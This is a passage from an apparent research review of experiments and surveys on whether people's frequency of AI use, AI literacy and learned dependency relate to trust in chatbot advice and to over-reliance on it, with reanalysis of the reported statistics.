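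A single session is too short to show some effects of experience. Habits such as learned dependency form over months, and changes in how closely people supervise an AI may appear only over hundreds of sessions. The AI also changes over such periods. Every experiment described here compared people's trust with a fixed standard, but someone who has used chatbots for three years has used several generations of them, and some of what they learned is about models that no longer exist.

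## Experiments that compare people by their past use of AI

Some experiments give the same kind of advice to people who already differ in how much they have used AI. If frequent users follow the advice more often, or are better at judging when to follow it, their past use is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not assign it at random.

### How often people use AI

The jar-guessing experiment by Bo and colleagues directly tested whether frequency of chatbot use matters. The 397 participants with usable data, all online workers in the United States, estimated the contents of two jars and answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. They followed a two-step workflow and received advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. About 19% of participants used chatbots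 daily, a third used them weekly, and 30% used them rarely or never.

Frequent users followed the advice about as often as everyone else. Frequency of use correlated at 0.02 with switching to the AI's answer on the logic questions and at 0.06 with the weight of advice for the jars, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. But frequent users were slightly more likely to call the advice accurate (a correlation of 0.14) and helpful (0.13), and to say that it had made them more confident (0.12). Bo and colleagues conclude that familiarity was associated with a higher opinion of the advice but did not affect how often people relied on it.

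The contrast between opinion and behaviour is uncertain. With about 700 usable answers per task, the true correlation between frequency of use and the weight of advice could plausibly be between about −0.01 and 0.13, and the correlation with rated accuracy between about 0.04 and 0.24. These ranges overlap, so frequency might be equally weakly related to both. Two decisions about jars are also a noisy measure of a person's habits, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

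The result also does not show whether frequent users are better at telling right advice from wrong, because Bo and colleagues related frequency of use only to how often people followed advice overall. Suppose half the advice is wrong, daily users accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and occasional users accept 60% of each. Both groups would follow 60% of the advice, so frequency would be unrelated to following, even though only the daily users accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

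They did separate right from wrong advice when they compared four ways of presenting it. One group saw plain advice, a second saw it with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with the model's lower-confidence words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table gives the share of advice people accepted when it disagreed with their first answer. For the jars, accepting means moving more than halfway towards the AI's estimate, and advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the person's estimate.

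| Version of the advice | Logic: right advice accepted | Logic: wrong advice accepted | Jars: helpful advice accepted | Jars: unhelpful advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, discrimination was 10 percentage points with plain advice and 27 with the reminder. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. Highlighting and withholding the answer reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than the reminder did. They also reduced acceptance of right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. None of the changes significantly improved discrimination on the jar task. When participants had to work out the AI's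 estimate, they accepted good and bad advice equally often. The evidence that the reminder works therefore comes from one task, with a p-value of 0.04 among many comparisons.

On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes, so they think it would work best on new or occasional users. Their analysis of how often people used AI doesn't test this, because it adjusts for the version people saw but doesn't compare each version's effects on frequent and occasional users.

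In a writing task, frequent users of generative AI followed its advice more closely. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could press a button to see a plan from GPT-4. Frequent users were not significantly more likely to press it (a correlation of 0.06), but when they did, the plans they submitted were more similar to the AI's (a correlation of 0.16). On a scale of text similarity from 0 to 1, 53% of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of those written without it.

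The lack of a relation between past AI use and asking for advice is weak evidence, because 126 of the 200 participants asked every time, leaving little variation to explain. The researchers suggest that even regular users may never have thought of using AI to plan events. The correlation of 0.16 is also uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.30. It comes from the 184 people who asked at least once and was one of many secondary analyses.

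The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. Only 15% of the plans that people wrote with the AI's advice included that step, compared with 30% of those they wrote without it. But the plans written with advice also covered 55% of the points in a model answer, compared with 27%, so copying the AI's plan was not clearly a mistake. A second experiment, which randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, found smaller versions of both effects, so the advice evidently caused them. The correlation with how often people used AI concerns only how similar their text was to the AI's, so it doesn't show whether frequent users missed the removed step more often or benefited more from the advice.

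That second experiment also randomly assigned some participants to plan two events with AI advice. Everyone planned the first and fourth events alone, and the change in confidence in AI between those two events did not differ significantly between participants who had received advice and those who had not. Two events are far too few to represent ordinary use, but the result gives no sign that exposure alone builds trust quickly.

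Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, used a cruder measure, asking 298 people whether they had any previous experience with AI. Participants imagined working in a student support office and judged from real records whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated, non-generative AI gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. Past experience did not predict trust in this system, agreement with it, or over-reliance on it.

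A yes-or-no question puts someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe in the same group as someone who uses one all day. It also makes comparison difficult when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 90% of these participants said yes, only about 30 people would have said no, and the study could reliably detect only a difference in trust of about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average) or larger. Spillner and colleagues do not report the split, so their null result is weak evidence that past use makes no difference to trust.

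In the same study, trust in the AI and agreement with it had a correlation of 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. People who rated their knowledge of university studies highly trusted the AI more but did not agree with it more often.

Half the participants used a two-step workflow, and their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 58% higher than those of participants who saw the AI's answer at once. Some earlier studies had found the opposite. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's view of it. The effect may not generalise, because the study used only four wrong predictions and an imaginary job. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that two-step experiments understate how readily people accept wrong advice.

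### Trust and knowledge of AI

Measuring trust and knowledge of AI separately can show whether they relate to reliance in opposite ways. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six obscure factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further or look elsewhere, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Just over half of the participants used chatbots at least once a day.

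Frequency of use correlated at 0.33 with trust in chatbots and at 0.41 with chatbot literacy. Participants rated their own literacy by stating how familiar they were with seven AI-related items. The next table shows how the odds of each outcome differed for a person one standard deviation above average in trust or literacy, with the study's other measures held constant.

| Outcome | More trust | More chatbot literacy |
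|---|---|---|
| Accepting the chatbot's right answer | +72% | −14% (not significant) |
| Accepting the chatbot's wrong answer | +103% | −14% (not significant) |
| Finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | −31% | +51% |

Trust helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong, as one would expect if trusting people accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong. The result for literacy is more puzzling, because literate participants got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong without rejecting its wrong answers significantly more often. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer still had to find the right one. Suppose two people each reject 50 of 100 wrong answers, and the less literate one then finds the right answer 20 times. Raising the odds of a correct answer by half would give the more literate one 27 right answers,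 even though both relied on the chatbot's wrong answers equally often.

Literacy may also reduce over-reliance by an amount the study was too small to detect. The estimate of 14% lower odds is compatible with anything from about 38% lower to 20% higher. The analysis also controlled for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot. If literate people are better at spotting questions that are difficult for it, this adjustment removes part of literacy's effect on over-reliance.

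Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of these models because it correlated with trust (0.33) and literacy (0.41). Those correlations are not high enough to require leaving it out, and without it, the relationship between frequency itself and reliance in this experiment is unknown. The published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect through trust and literacy. For someone one standard deviation above average in frequency, the odds of accepting a right answer would be about 13% higher, the odds of accepting a wrong one about 19% higher, and the odds of finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong about 5% higher. So frequent users would accept somewhat more of the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, but their literacy would roughly offset the harm. The estimate ignores any other way frequent use might affect reliance, and the coefficients behind it are uncertain.

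These differences remained even though participants could check the answers. While 82 participants opened web pages other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 never opened any. Participants with more trust checked less, but literacy was not significantly related to checking. Opening more of these pages did not predict accuracy, although consulting another AI tool did. Participants rated their trust after the task, so catching an error may have lowered it.

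People who know more about AI do not necessarily judge their own performance with it more accurately. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people attempted 20 LSAT logic problems with ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once per problem. They solved 13 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly scored no better (a correlation of −0.06) but overestimated their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21). The overestimate grew by about 0.8 of a problem for each standard deviation of technical understanding.

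The finding concerns only one part of AI literacy. The questionnaire also covered critical appraisal of AI and practical skill in applying it, and neither was significantly related to overestimation. People who scored higher on any of the three parts were more confident in their answers, but no better at telling which were right.

Participants misjudged their own scores largely because they misjudged ChatGPT. About 59% said they relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. On average, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, but the true figure was about 13.7. This is overtrust in Lee and See's sense, and the error is nearly the same size as the one participants made about their own scores.

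Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with about 500 people in all. Participants were promised extra pay for judging their performance accurately, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain their overconfidence. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* presents the result as a consequence of using AI more, but the correlation of 0.21 is between overconfidence and self-rated technical understanding, which someone can have without using chatbots often. Because participants rated their own understanding, people who generally rate themselves highly would tend to overstate both their knowledge and their scores.

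### Learned dependency

*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) examines the habit of turning to AI rather than how much people use it. Participants first completed a questionnaire on learned dependency. They then saw a set of hospital discharge instructions on the same screen as a version written by GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI version that was either faithful to the original or contained altered medical details. Participants could find the errors by comparing the two texts, without any medical knowledge. They then rated their trust but made no decision.

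The first experiment involved 338 students, nearly all in business or economics, and its altered texts had errors in three places. The second involved 563 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and its altered texts had errors in six places. In both, people with higher learned dependency trusted the AI version more, and their trust depended less on whether it was accurate. Putting key passages in bold made no significant difference.

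The second experiment's coefficients show how large the difference was. Trust and dependency both ran from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted the average dependency score from each person's score before the analysis. If *D* is the number of points by which someone's dependency exceeds the average, the gap between trust in an accurate text and trust in an altered one is:

trust gap = 0.203 − 0.459 × *D*

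A person of average dependency trusts the accurate text 0.203 points more than the altered text. This gap shrinks by 0.459 for each additional point of dependency, so it is 0.662 at one point below the average and −0.256 at one point above, which would mean trusting the altered text slightly more. The gap reaches zero at about 0.44 points above the average.

Careless reading could eliminate the difference in trust between the accurate and altered texts, but it should not reverse it. The reversal may come from fitting a straight line to ratings that cannot go above 5. As dependence rises from one point below average to one point above, predicted trust rises by 1.64 points for the altered text and 0.73 for the accurate one. Highly dependent people probably saw little or no difference between the texts, and there is no good reason to think they trusted the altered one more.

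The first experiment's coefficients, 2.107 for accuracy and −0.399 for the change per point of dependency, are not suited to the same calculation. The 2.107 more likely describes the gap for a person with a dependency score of zero, which the scale does not allow, than the gap for the average student. The paper describes the dependency scores as centred in this experiment too, but a gap of 2.107 for the average student would be more than half the length of the scale, and the estimate is far less precise than in the second experiment.

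Ahmed and colleagues suggest that habitual reliance reduces scrutiny. Their experiments show that accuracy affected trust, because they randomised accuracy. But they did not randomise dependency, so highly dependent people may have been less careful readers before they used a chatbot. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content. They would score high on dependency and report high trust whichever text they saw, which would produce much the same pattern. Only about 1% of participants gave the same response to every item on a scale, but this rules out only the most extreme form of this tendency.

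The dependency and trust questionnaires also overlap. In the first experiment, they did not clearly measure different things. In the second, they still correlated at 0.64, and two of the four trust items were about AI tools in general ("I trust AI tools") rather than the text on the screen. Part of the link between dependency and trust may therefore exist because the questions are similar. The overlap explains the weaker sensitivity to errors less well, a finding that appeared in both experiments.

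### Whether measures, tasks or sample sizes explain the differences

| Study | Measure of experience | Task | Trust or confidence | Reliance or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Frequency of use | Logic questions and jar estimates | Slightly higher opinion of the advice | No clear relation with following it |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Frequency of use | Planning events | Relation with frequency not given | Closer copying, but no more requests for advice |
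| Spillner and colleagues | Any past experience, yes or no | Predicting student dropout | No relation | No relation with agreement or over-reliance |
| Yazan and colleagues | Frequency of use and self-rated literacy | Factual questions | More trust among frequent users | Literacy helped when the chatbot was wrong; frequency untested |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated literacy | Logic problems | More confidence; more overestimation with technical understanding | No better scores |
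| Ahmed and colleagues | Learned dependency | Comparing medical texts | More trust and less sensitivity to errors | Not measured |

Differences in measures explain much of the disagreement about trust. Trust's correlation with frequency of use is 0.12 to 0.14 when people rate advice they have just seen, much of it wrong, and 0.33 when they rate chatbots in general. The correlation reaches 0.64 when use is measured by a dependency scale instead of frequency and some of the trust questions are also general. It rises as the questions about use and the questions about trust come closer to measuring the same attitude.

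Frequent users can trust AI more without following it much more, partly because trust and following are only weakly correlated. Yazan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between frequency of use and trust, and Spillner and colleagues found one of 0.25 between trust and agreement with the AI. If frequency affects following only through trust, the two should correlate at about 0.33 × 0.25, or 0.08. That is close to the 0.06 for the jars and within the uncertainty around the 0.16 for event plans. The calculation combines different people and systems, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows that the results on trust and on behaviour need not conflict.

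Self-ratings are a particular problem when measuring literacy. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) evaluated an AI literacy workshop and found that students' self-reported generative AI literacy predicted neither how they managed an LLM's help in a science task nor how well they did. The workshop also affected behaviour more clearly than it affected self-ratings. If the scales mostly measure how competent people feel, that would help explain why higher scores on them went with confidence but not with better performance in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. It would also make the benefit of literacy in the study by Yazan and colleagues harder to explain, and that finding needs to be replicated with a test of actual knowledge.

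The evidence that tasks matter is weaker. Logic puzzles and jar estimates are very different tasks, yet how often participants used AI had almost no relation to how much they followed its advice on either. Requiring people to answer before they see the advice might keep their habits from showing. That would explain why Bo and colleagues found almost no relation, while Colombatto and colleagues, who didn't require a first answer, found that frequent users copied the AI more closely. Spillner and colleagues tested both workflows, and past experience made no reliable difference in either, although their yes-or-no question could easily have missed one. Writing may also be a special case, because frequent users may be more used to pasting in AI text and editing it lightly. That would make their text more similar to the AI's even if they judged its advice no differently.

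Chance alone could explain why the studies differ on whether people who use AI more often also follow its recommendations more often. Sampling error could easily produce the gap between correlations of 0.16 and 0.06, and even the gap between 0.16 and 0.02 is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. If the true correlation were 0.10 everywhere, a study of 184 people would detect it only about one time in four, so a significant result in one study and a null result in another would be unsurprising.

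None of these experiments directly tested whether frequent users are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and low statistical power is a more serious obstacle to finding out. In a design like that of Yazan and colleagues, each person sees three right answers and three wrong ones. If someone accepts about half of each, chance alone gives their discrimination score a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. Suppose people's true discrimination has a standard deviation of 10 points and correlates at 0.30 with frequency of use. This noise would shrink the observed correlation to about 0.07, and researchers would need roughly 1,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers per person, they would need only about 170.

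## Surveys of AI use, AI knowledge and trust

Surveys can reach thousands of people, including many who would never sign up for a chatbot experiment. They also cover everyday use, in which people ask their own questions and live with the results. Sobolev and Sleboda (2025), in *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, analysed answers from 10,035 adults in a nationally representative US panel. In 2024, 24% of them had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, 48% had heard of such systems but never used one, and the rest had not heard of them or were not sure.

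Survey researchers rarely know whether the advice people received was right. Someone who reports following a chatbot's health advice without checking it may have followed excellent or dangerous advice. Following advice without checking it is therefore not the same as over-reliance, and researchers cannot calculate a discrimination score from such answers. The answers can still show whether people who use AI more, or know more about it, trust it more and check it less.

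### Use and trust

Sobolev and Sleboda asked respondents how much they would trust an AI's health diagnosis compared with a human expert's. Only 15% would trust it as much or more. The odds of giving this answer (the share who gave it divided by the share who did not) were about 90% higher among people who had used a chatbot than among people who had not heard of chatbots or weren't sure. They were also 74% higher among people who had heard of chatbots but never used one, and users' odds were only about 9% higher than this group's. Most of the difference was therefore between two groups that had not used chatbots. Some of it may come from the coding, because they counted "not sure" as a lack of trust, and people who have never heard of ChatGPT are probably unsure more often.

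In a second survey, 713 members of the panel read a short description of an AI system that detects early signs of cervical cancer in photographs. Here, people who had used a chatbot did trust the system slightly more, but those who had only heard of one did not. Chatbot users also reported understanding the system better. But using a chatbot provides no evidence about how well a different program reads medical images. Either chatbot users applied their expectations of one kind of AI to another, as people did between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, or people who like AI in general are the ones who try chatbots.

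*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 934 adults, two thirds of them with a university degree, using a new ten-item trust questionnaire. People who used AI more often trusted it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.31), as did those who used it more broadly (0.18), after adjusting for age, education and other background factors.

A third of the questionnaire's total score comes from three conditional items, such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". These items measure which explanations people want, and someone who distrusts AI could agree with all of them. A person who gives 2 out of 5 to every statement about what AI can do, and 5 to all three conditional statements, scores 3 overall, the same as someone who answers 3 throughout. When Lai and colleagues analysed the parts of the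 questionnaire together, higher scores on the conditional items went with less frequent use. The link between use and present trust may therefore be stronger than 0.31.

Lai and colleagues also classified about 150,000 posts on the Chinese social network Weibo that discussed the social effects of generative AI between January 2023 and August 2024. After they adjusted for topic and search term, the balance of positive and negative posts did not shift systematically. If use itself builds trust, public opinion should have become more favorable as more people tried the tools. But the result is weak evidence against a general rise in trust, because people who post about AI are not typical users and the posts come from different people each month.

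Frequent users also worry less about relying on AI too much. Oh, Talton and Bui (2026) surveyed 93 graduate and postdoctoral trainees in the biosciences at the University of California, Los Angeles, before a compulsory ethics course, in *Engagement Intensity as a Learner-Modeling Signal for Adaptive AI Ethics Instruction*. Those who used LLMs more often agreed more that LLMs give accurate scientific information (a correlation of 0.37) and that they could tell correct LLM output from incorrect (0.28). They agreed less that over-reliance might impair their critical thinking (−0.35). Even daily users mostly accepted this warning, though, with a median answer of 4 out of 5, compared with 5 in every other group. Nobody tested whether frequent users really were better at spotting errors.

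In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with generative AI. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Confidence in the AI may have been higher on tasks that needed less thought, so this result does not show that trust makes people careless. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to turn notes into a table has good reason to be confident in it and little to think critically about. The workers also judged their own critical thinking, and people may not notice when they have stopped looking for errors.

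### Knowledge of how chatbots work and unchecked health advice

*Mechanism Awareness and Unverified Reliance on Generative AI for Health Information* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, August 2026) reports a survey of adults in Poland that measured both knowledge and behaviour. The researchers recruited people through an open link and weighted the 3,348 valid responses to match the population by sex, age, education, region and size of settlement. They scored knowledge from 0 to 3 using three statements about how chatbots produce answers, and counted "don't know" as not aware. The behaviour they measured was acting on a chatbot's health advice without checking it independently. The main analyses covered the 2,590 respondents who had used chatbots for health questions.

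Before adjustment, people who knew more about how chatbots work were about as likely as others to follow advice unchecked (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference; the data were compatible with values from 0.81 to 1.18). Wójcik and colleagues then adjusted for seven characteristics chosen in advance, including how often people used chatbots, and the odds ratio fell to 0.61 (0.49 to 0.76). The drop came from adjusting for frequency of use. If 30% of a group follow advice unchecked, an odds ratio of 0.61 would lower that to about 21%.

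Knowledge of AI can have no association with behaviour overall but a clear one among people who use chatbots equally often. The example below uses invented numbers for 600 people. Each cell gives the number who follow advice without checking it.

| | Unaware of how chatbots work | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 40 of 200 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Heavy users | 50 of 100 (50%) | 78 of 200 (39%) |
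| Everyone | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |

Among both light and heavy users, aware people follow advice unchecked less often than unaware people. But aware people are twice as likely to be heavy users, who follow advice unchecked far more often than light users. These two differences cancel exactly in the totals, so the two groups follow advice unchecked equally often overall. Combining the rows for light and heavy users with a standard method gives an odds ratio of about 0.6, close to the adjusted figure from Poland.

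The choice between the two figures depends on why aware people use chatbots more. If people learn how chatbots work by using them, frequent use makes them both more knowledgeable and more likely to follow advice without checking it. Comparing all aware people with all unaware people then mixes the effect of knowledge with the effect of heavy use. Adjusting for use separates the two effects, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate of what knowledge does. Adjustment may also be fair because heavy users have more opportunities to act on unchecked advice. A person who skips the check on one answer in twenty has a 40% chance of having done so at least once after ten answers, and a 99% chance after a hundred. If respondents are reporting whether they have ever acted on unchecked advice, it makes sense to compare people who have received similar numbers of answers.

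The adjusted figure is misleading if knowledge leads people to use chatbots more. Suppose a course teaches the 300 unaware people in the table how chatbots work. If their use doesn't change, the share who follow unchecked advice will fall to 12% of the 200 light users and 39% of the 100 heavy users, for a total of 63 people instead of 90. But suppose the course also makes chatbots seem more useful, and 100 of the light users become heavy users. Then 12 of the remaining light users and 78 of the heavy users will follow unchecked advice, which is 90 people again. The course has made people more careful at any given level of use but hasn't changed the total who follow unchecked advice, so the raw figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to fund it.

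Adjusting for use can even create an association between knowledge and reliance when knowledge has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 400 people, half are aware and half are trusting by temperament, with 100 people in each of the four combinations. Trusting people follow advice unchecked 50% of the time and the others 10%, regardless of awareness. Everyone who is aware, trusting or both becomes a heavy user. Overall, aware and unaware people follow advice unchecked equally often, 30% of the time. Among heavy users, however, aware people do so 30% of the time and unaware people 50%, because all the unaware heavy users are trusting. A researcher who compared only heavy users would wrongly conclude that knowledge makes people careful.

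A survey taken at one moment cannot determine which of these accounts fits Poland, and more than one may be partly true. Two other results suggest caution about the 0.61. When Wójcik and colleagues adjusted for how often people used chatbots for health questions, rather than for any purpose, the odds ratio was 0.81, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the measure of use. The association between knowledge and unchecked following also varied with how often people used chatbots, so a single adjusted figure does not describe everyone. Wójcik and colleagues conclude that teaching people how chatbots work is not a sufficient safety measure. The raw result supports this conclusion, and the adjusted result is consistent with it.

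They found a much stronger association with the qualities that make an answer persuasive, such as detail, coherence and agreement with what the user already believes. People who relied more on these cues had 3.75 times the odds of ending their search after a convincing answer, even after full adjustment. Being persuaded by a convincing answer and stopping after one are nearly the same thing, so this result is less informative than its size suggests. It fits the argument by Ibrahim and colleagues that people mistake polish for reliability, and knowing how a language model works may do little to make its prose less persuasive.

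### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Survey researchers often ask people how much they know about AI instead of testing them. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, did so with 1,762 American adults in June 2024. Participants read about a doctor of average experience. The researchers randomly varied whether the description left out AI or presented the doctor as not using it, using AI such as ChatGPT moderately, or using it extensively. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to consult the doctor averaged 0.63 when the doctor did not use AI, 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 with moderate use, and about 0.30 with extensive use.

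This aversion was weaker among people who used AI more often, and the difference was statistically significant. It was stronger among people who said they knew more about AI, but that difference was less than half the size and could well be due to chance (p = 0.08). Pearson gave this second result more weight in the press article *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?*, reporting that people who rank themselves among the best informed tend to mistrust AI-assisted diagnoses. The article relayed three possible explanations from Chen and Cui: informed people may know about real limitations of generative AI, they may be confident in mistaken beliefs about what medical AI cannot do, or they may overestimate their own knowledge while underestimating the technology. All three are plausible, but the result needs to be replicated first.

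In China, by contrast, people who rated their own AI literacy highly trusted generative AI far more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.69, more than double the one for frequency of use. A relation this strong is suspicious, as is the link between learned dependency and trust in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, because some people agree with most statements and the two questionnaires may overlap. In the survey by Oh and colleagues, trainees who felt more familiar with LLMs also trusted them more for complex questions (a correlation of 0.28). Having taken a course or workshop on AI or a related computational subject made no reliable difference to any of the answers, but with 51 trained and 40 untrained respondents, the survey could have detected only a fairly large difference.

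Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and measured receptivity, meaning people's inclination to use AI or have it used. In six studies of individuals, low scorers were generally more receptive. A comparison of 27 countries gave a similar result, though countries differ in many respects besides their knowledge of AI. Most people polled across several groups, including 36 insurance executives, expected the opposite, that those who know more about AI would want it more.

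| Participants | What the researchers measured | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 American students | Willingness to have AI write assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |

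These correlations were calculated from the published test statistics. They vary considerably, and the relation nearly disappears when people think about AI in general instead of particular tasks. Tully and colleagues attribute the relation to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program could write a funny story without a sense of humour are awed when it does, and this makes them want to use it. In the last study in the table, low scorers did report more awe. They were also more willing to use AI even though they trusted it less, rating it as less capable and fearing it more.

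Careless answering may account for some of the result. In the study of past use, the average answer was below "once or twice", so anyone who clicked at random would have looked like a frequent user who knew little about AI. They would also have scored badly on any other test, and scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature did correlate at −0.24 with use of AI tools. Knowledge of AI still predicted lower use after Tully and colleagues controlled for general knowledge, but careless answering could produce that too, because both quizzes are imperfect measures of attention. Among the students, 42% failed an attention check, though the finding held when the researchers excluded them.

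Their final study is the most direct evidence on whether knowledge makes people choosier about when to use AI. About 1,000 members of a consumer panel said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for ten tasks. Half saw tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and the other half saw related tasks that don't, such as checking facts and sources. Compared with low scorers, high scorers were less keen on AI for the first kind of task and keener on it for the second.

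Tully and colleagues present this as support for the magic explanation, but it also shows that more knowledgeable people differentiated more sharply between tasks. Among people with average scores, preference for AI was 1.17 points higher, on a seven-point scale, for tasks that don't need human qualities than for tasks that do. The gap was roughly 1.7 points for people who scored three questions higher, about one standard deviation, and roughly 0.6 for people who scored three questions lower. This resembles what Lee and See call specificity, although nobody checked whether the distinctions matched what AI does well. A similar pattern would also appear if people with low scores tended to answer near the middle of the scale whatever the task.

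The topics a test covers also matter. In *Information Foraging With Generative AI*, Klein-Avraham, Jonas and colleagues (2026) gave 562 people in Germany and 500 in Israel six true-or-false questions about what AI is and how it works, and three about its limits as a source of information. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers among the 413 who used generative AI at least several times a month.

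In Germany, the group that used generative AI the most knew the least about its limits. In this group, 71% used it every day, and all of them used it for scientific information. On average, they correctly answered 3.7 of the six questions about how it works, but only 0.3 of the three about its limits. Guessing would have given 1.5, so they either admitted that they didn't know or held mistaken beliefs. In Israel, the group with the most daily users knew the most about the limits, with 2.3 of the three correct, so heavy use evidently doesn't always lead to the same level of knowledge. The German group's exact profile is uncertain because it contained only 24 people, and one common criterion favoured dividing the German sample into two groups instead of the researchers' four.

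Klein-Avraham and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people who knew more about the limits of generative AI trusted it less. *When ignorance induces reliance* (2026), published in *Public Understanding of Science*, examines the same kind of knowledge in health decisions.

On balance, self-rated and tested knowledge tend to go with different attitudes to AI. People who say they know a lot about AI usually report more trust in it, while people who do well on tests are less eager to give it human-seeming tasks, and those who know its limits trust it less. There are exceptions on both sides. Chen and Cui's self-described experts were, if anything, more sceptical, and Tully and colleagues' high scorers thought AI more capable. The studies also measured different outcomes in different countries, which makes them harder to compare. For a firmer answer, researchers would need to give the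 same people both kinds of measure and then ask them to judge the same advice. Until then, a survey that reports an effect of "AI literacy" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measured self-rated or tested knowledge.

### Does reliance peak at a middling level of knowledge?

Reliance on AI may rise and then fall as people learn more about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overestimate themselves most. Their article appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

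Horowitz and Kahn tested the idea in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the recommendation right or wrong. The algorithm was imaginary and not generative. The researchers also combined three measures into an index of AI background: familiarity from news and conversation, experience with coding and AI applications, and a two-question quiz. The next table gives the predicted share of rounds in which people changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

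| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures show the predicted rise and fall, but the evidence for the fall is weaker. The published coefficients for the combined index give 16% only at a score of 1, which no respondent reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, they give about 19%, almost the same as at the lowest score. They also put the peak at about 0.42, while three quarters of respondents scored below 0.31, so most people were on the rising part of the curve. Simple averages calculated without the model peak earlier, near the average score of 0.23, and then decline, so the fall is not purely a product of the fitted curve. On the quiz, only 25 of 9,016 respondents reached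 the top of the scale by answering both questions fully correctly.

The evidence for Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is indirect too, because they did not measure whether people with a little knowledge overestimated it. RealKM (2025) reports that the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared in studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people solved logic problems with AI. Those studies concern skill at the problems rather than knowledge of AI, so they don't refute the explanation, but they suggest that the effect may not carry over unchanged to work with AI.

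Skill at the task mattered about as much as AI background. People who identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified all five. This difference is desirable if people with more domain knowledge need advice less, and it means that a study of AI knowledge can reach wrong conclusions if it ignores knowledge of the subject.

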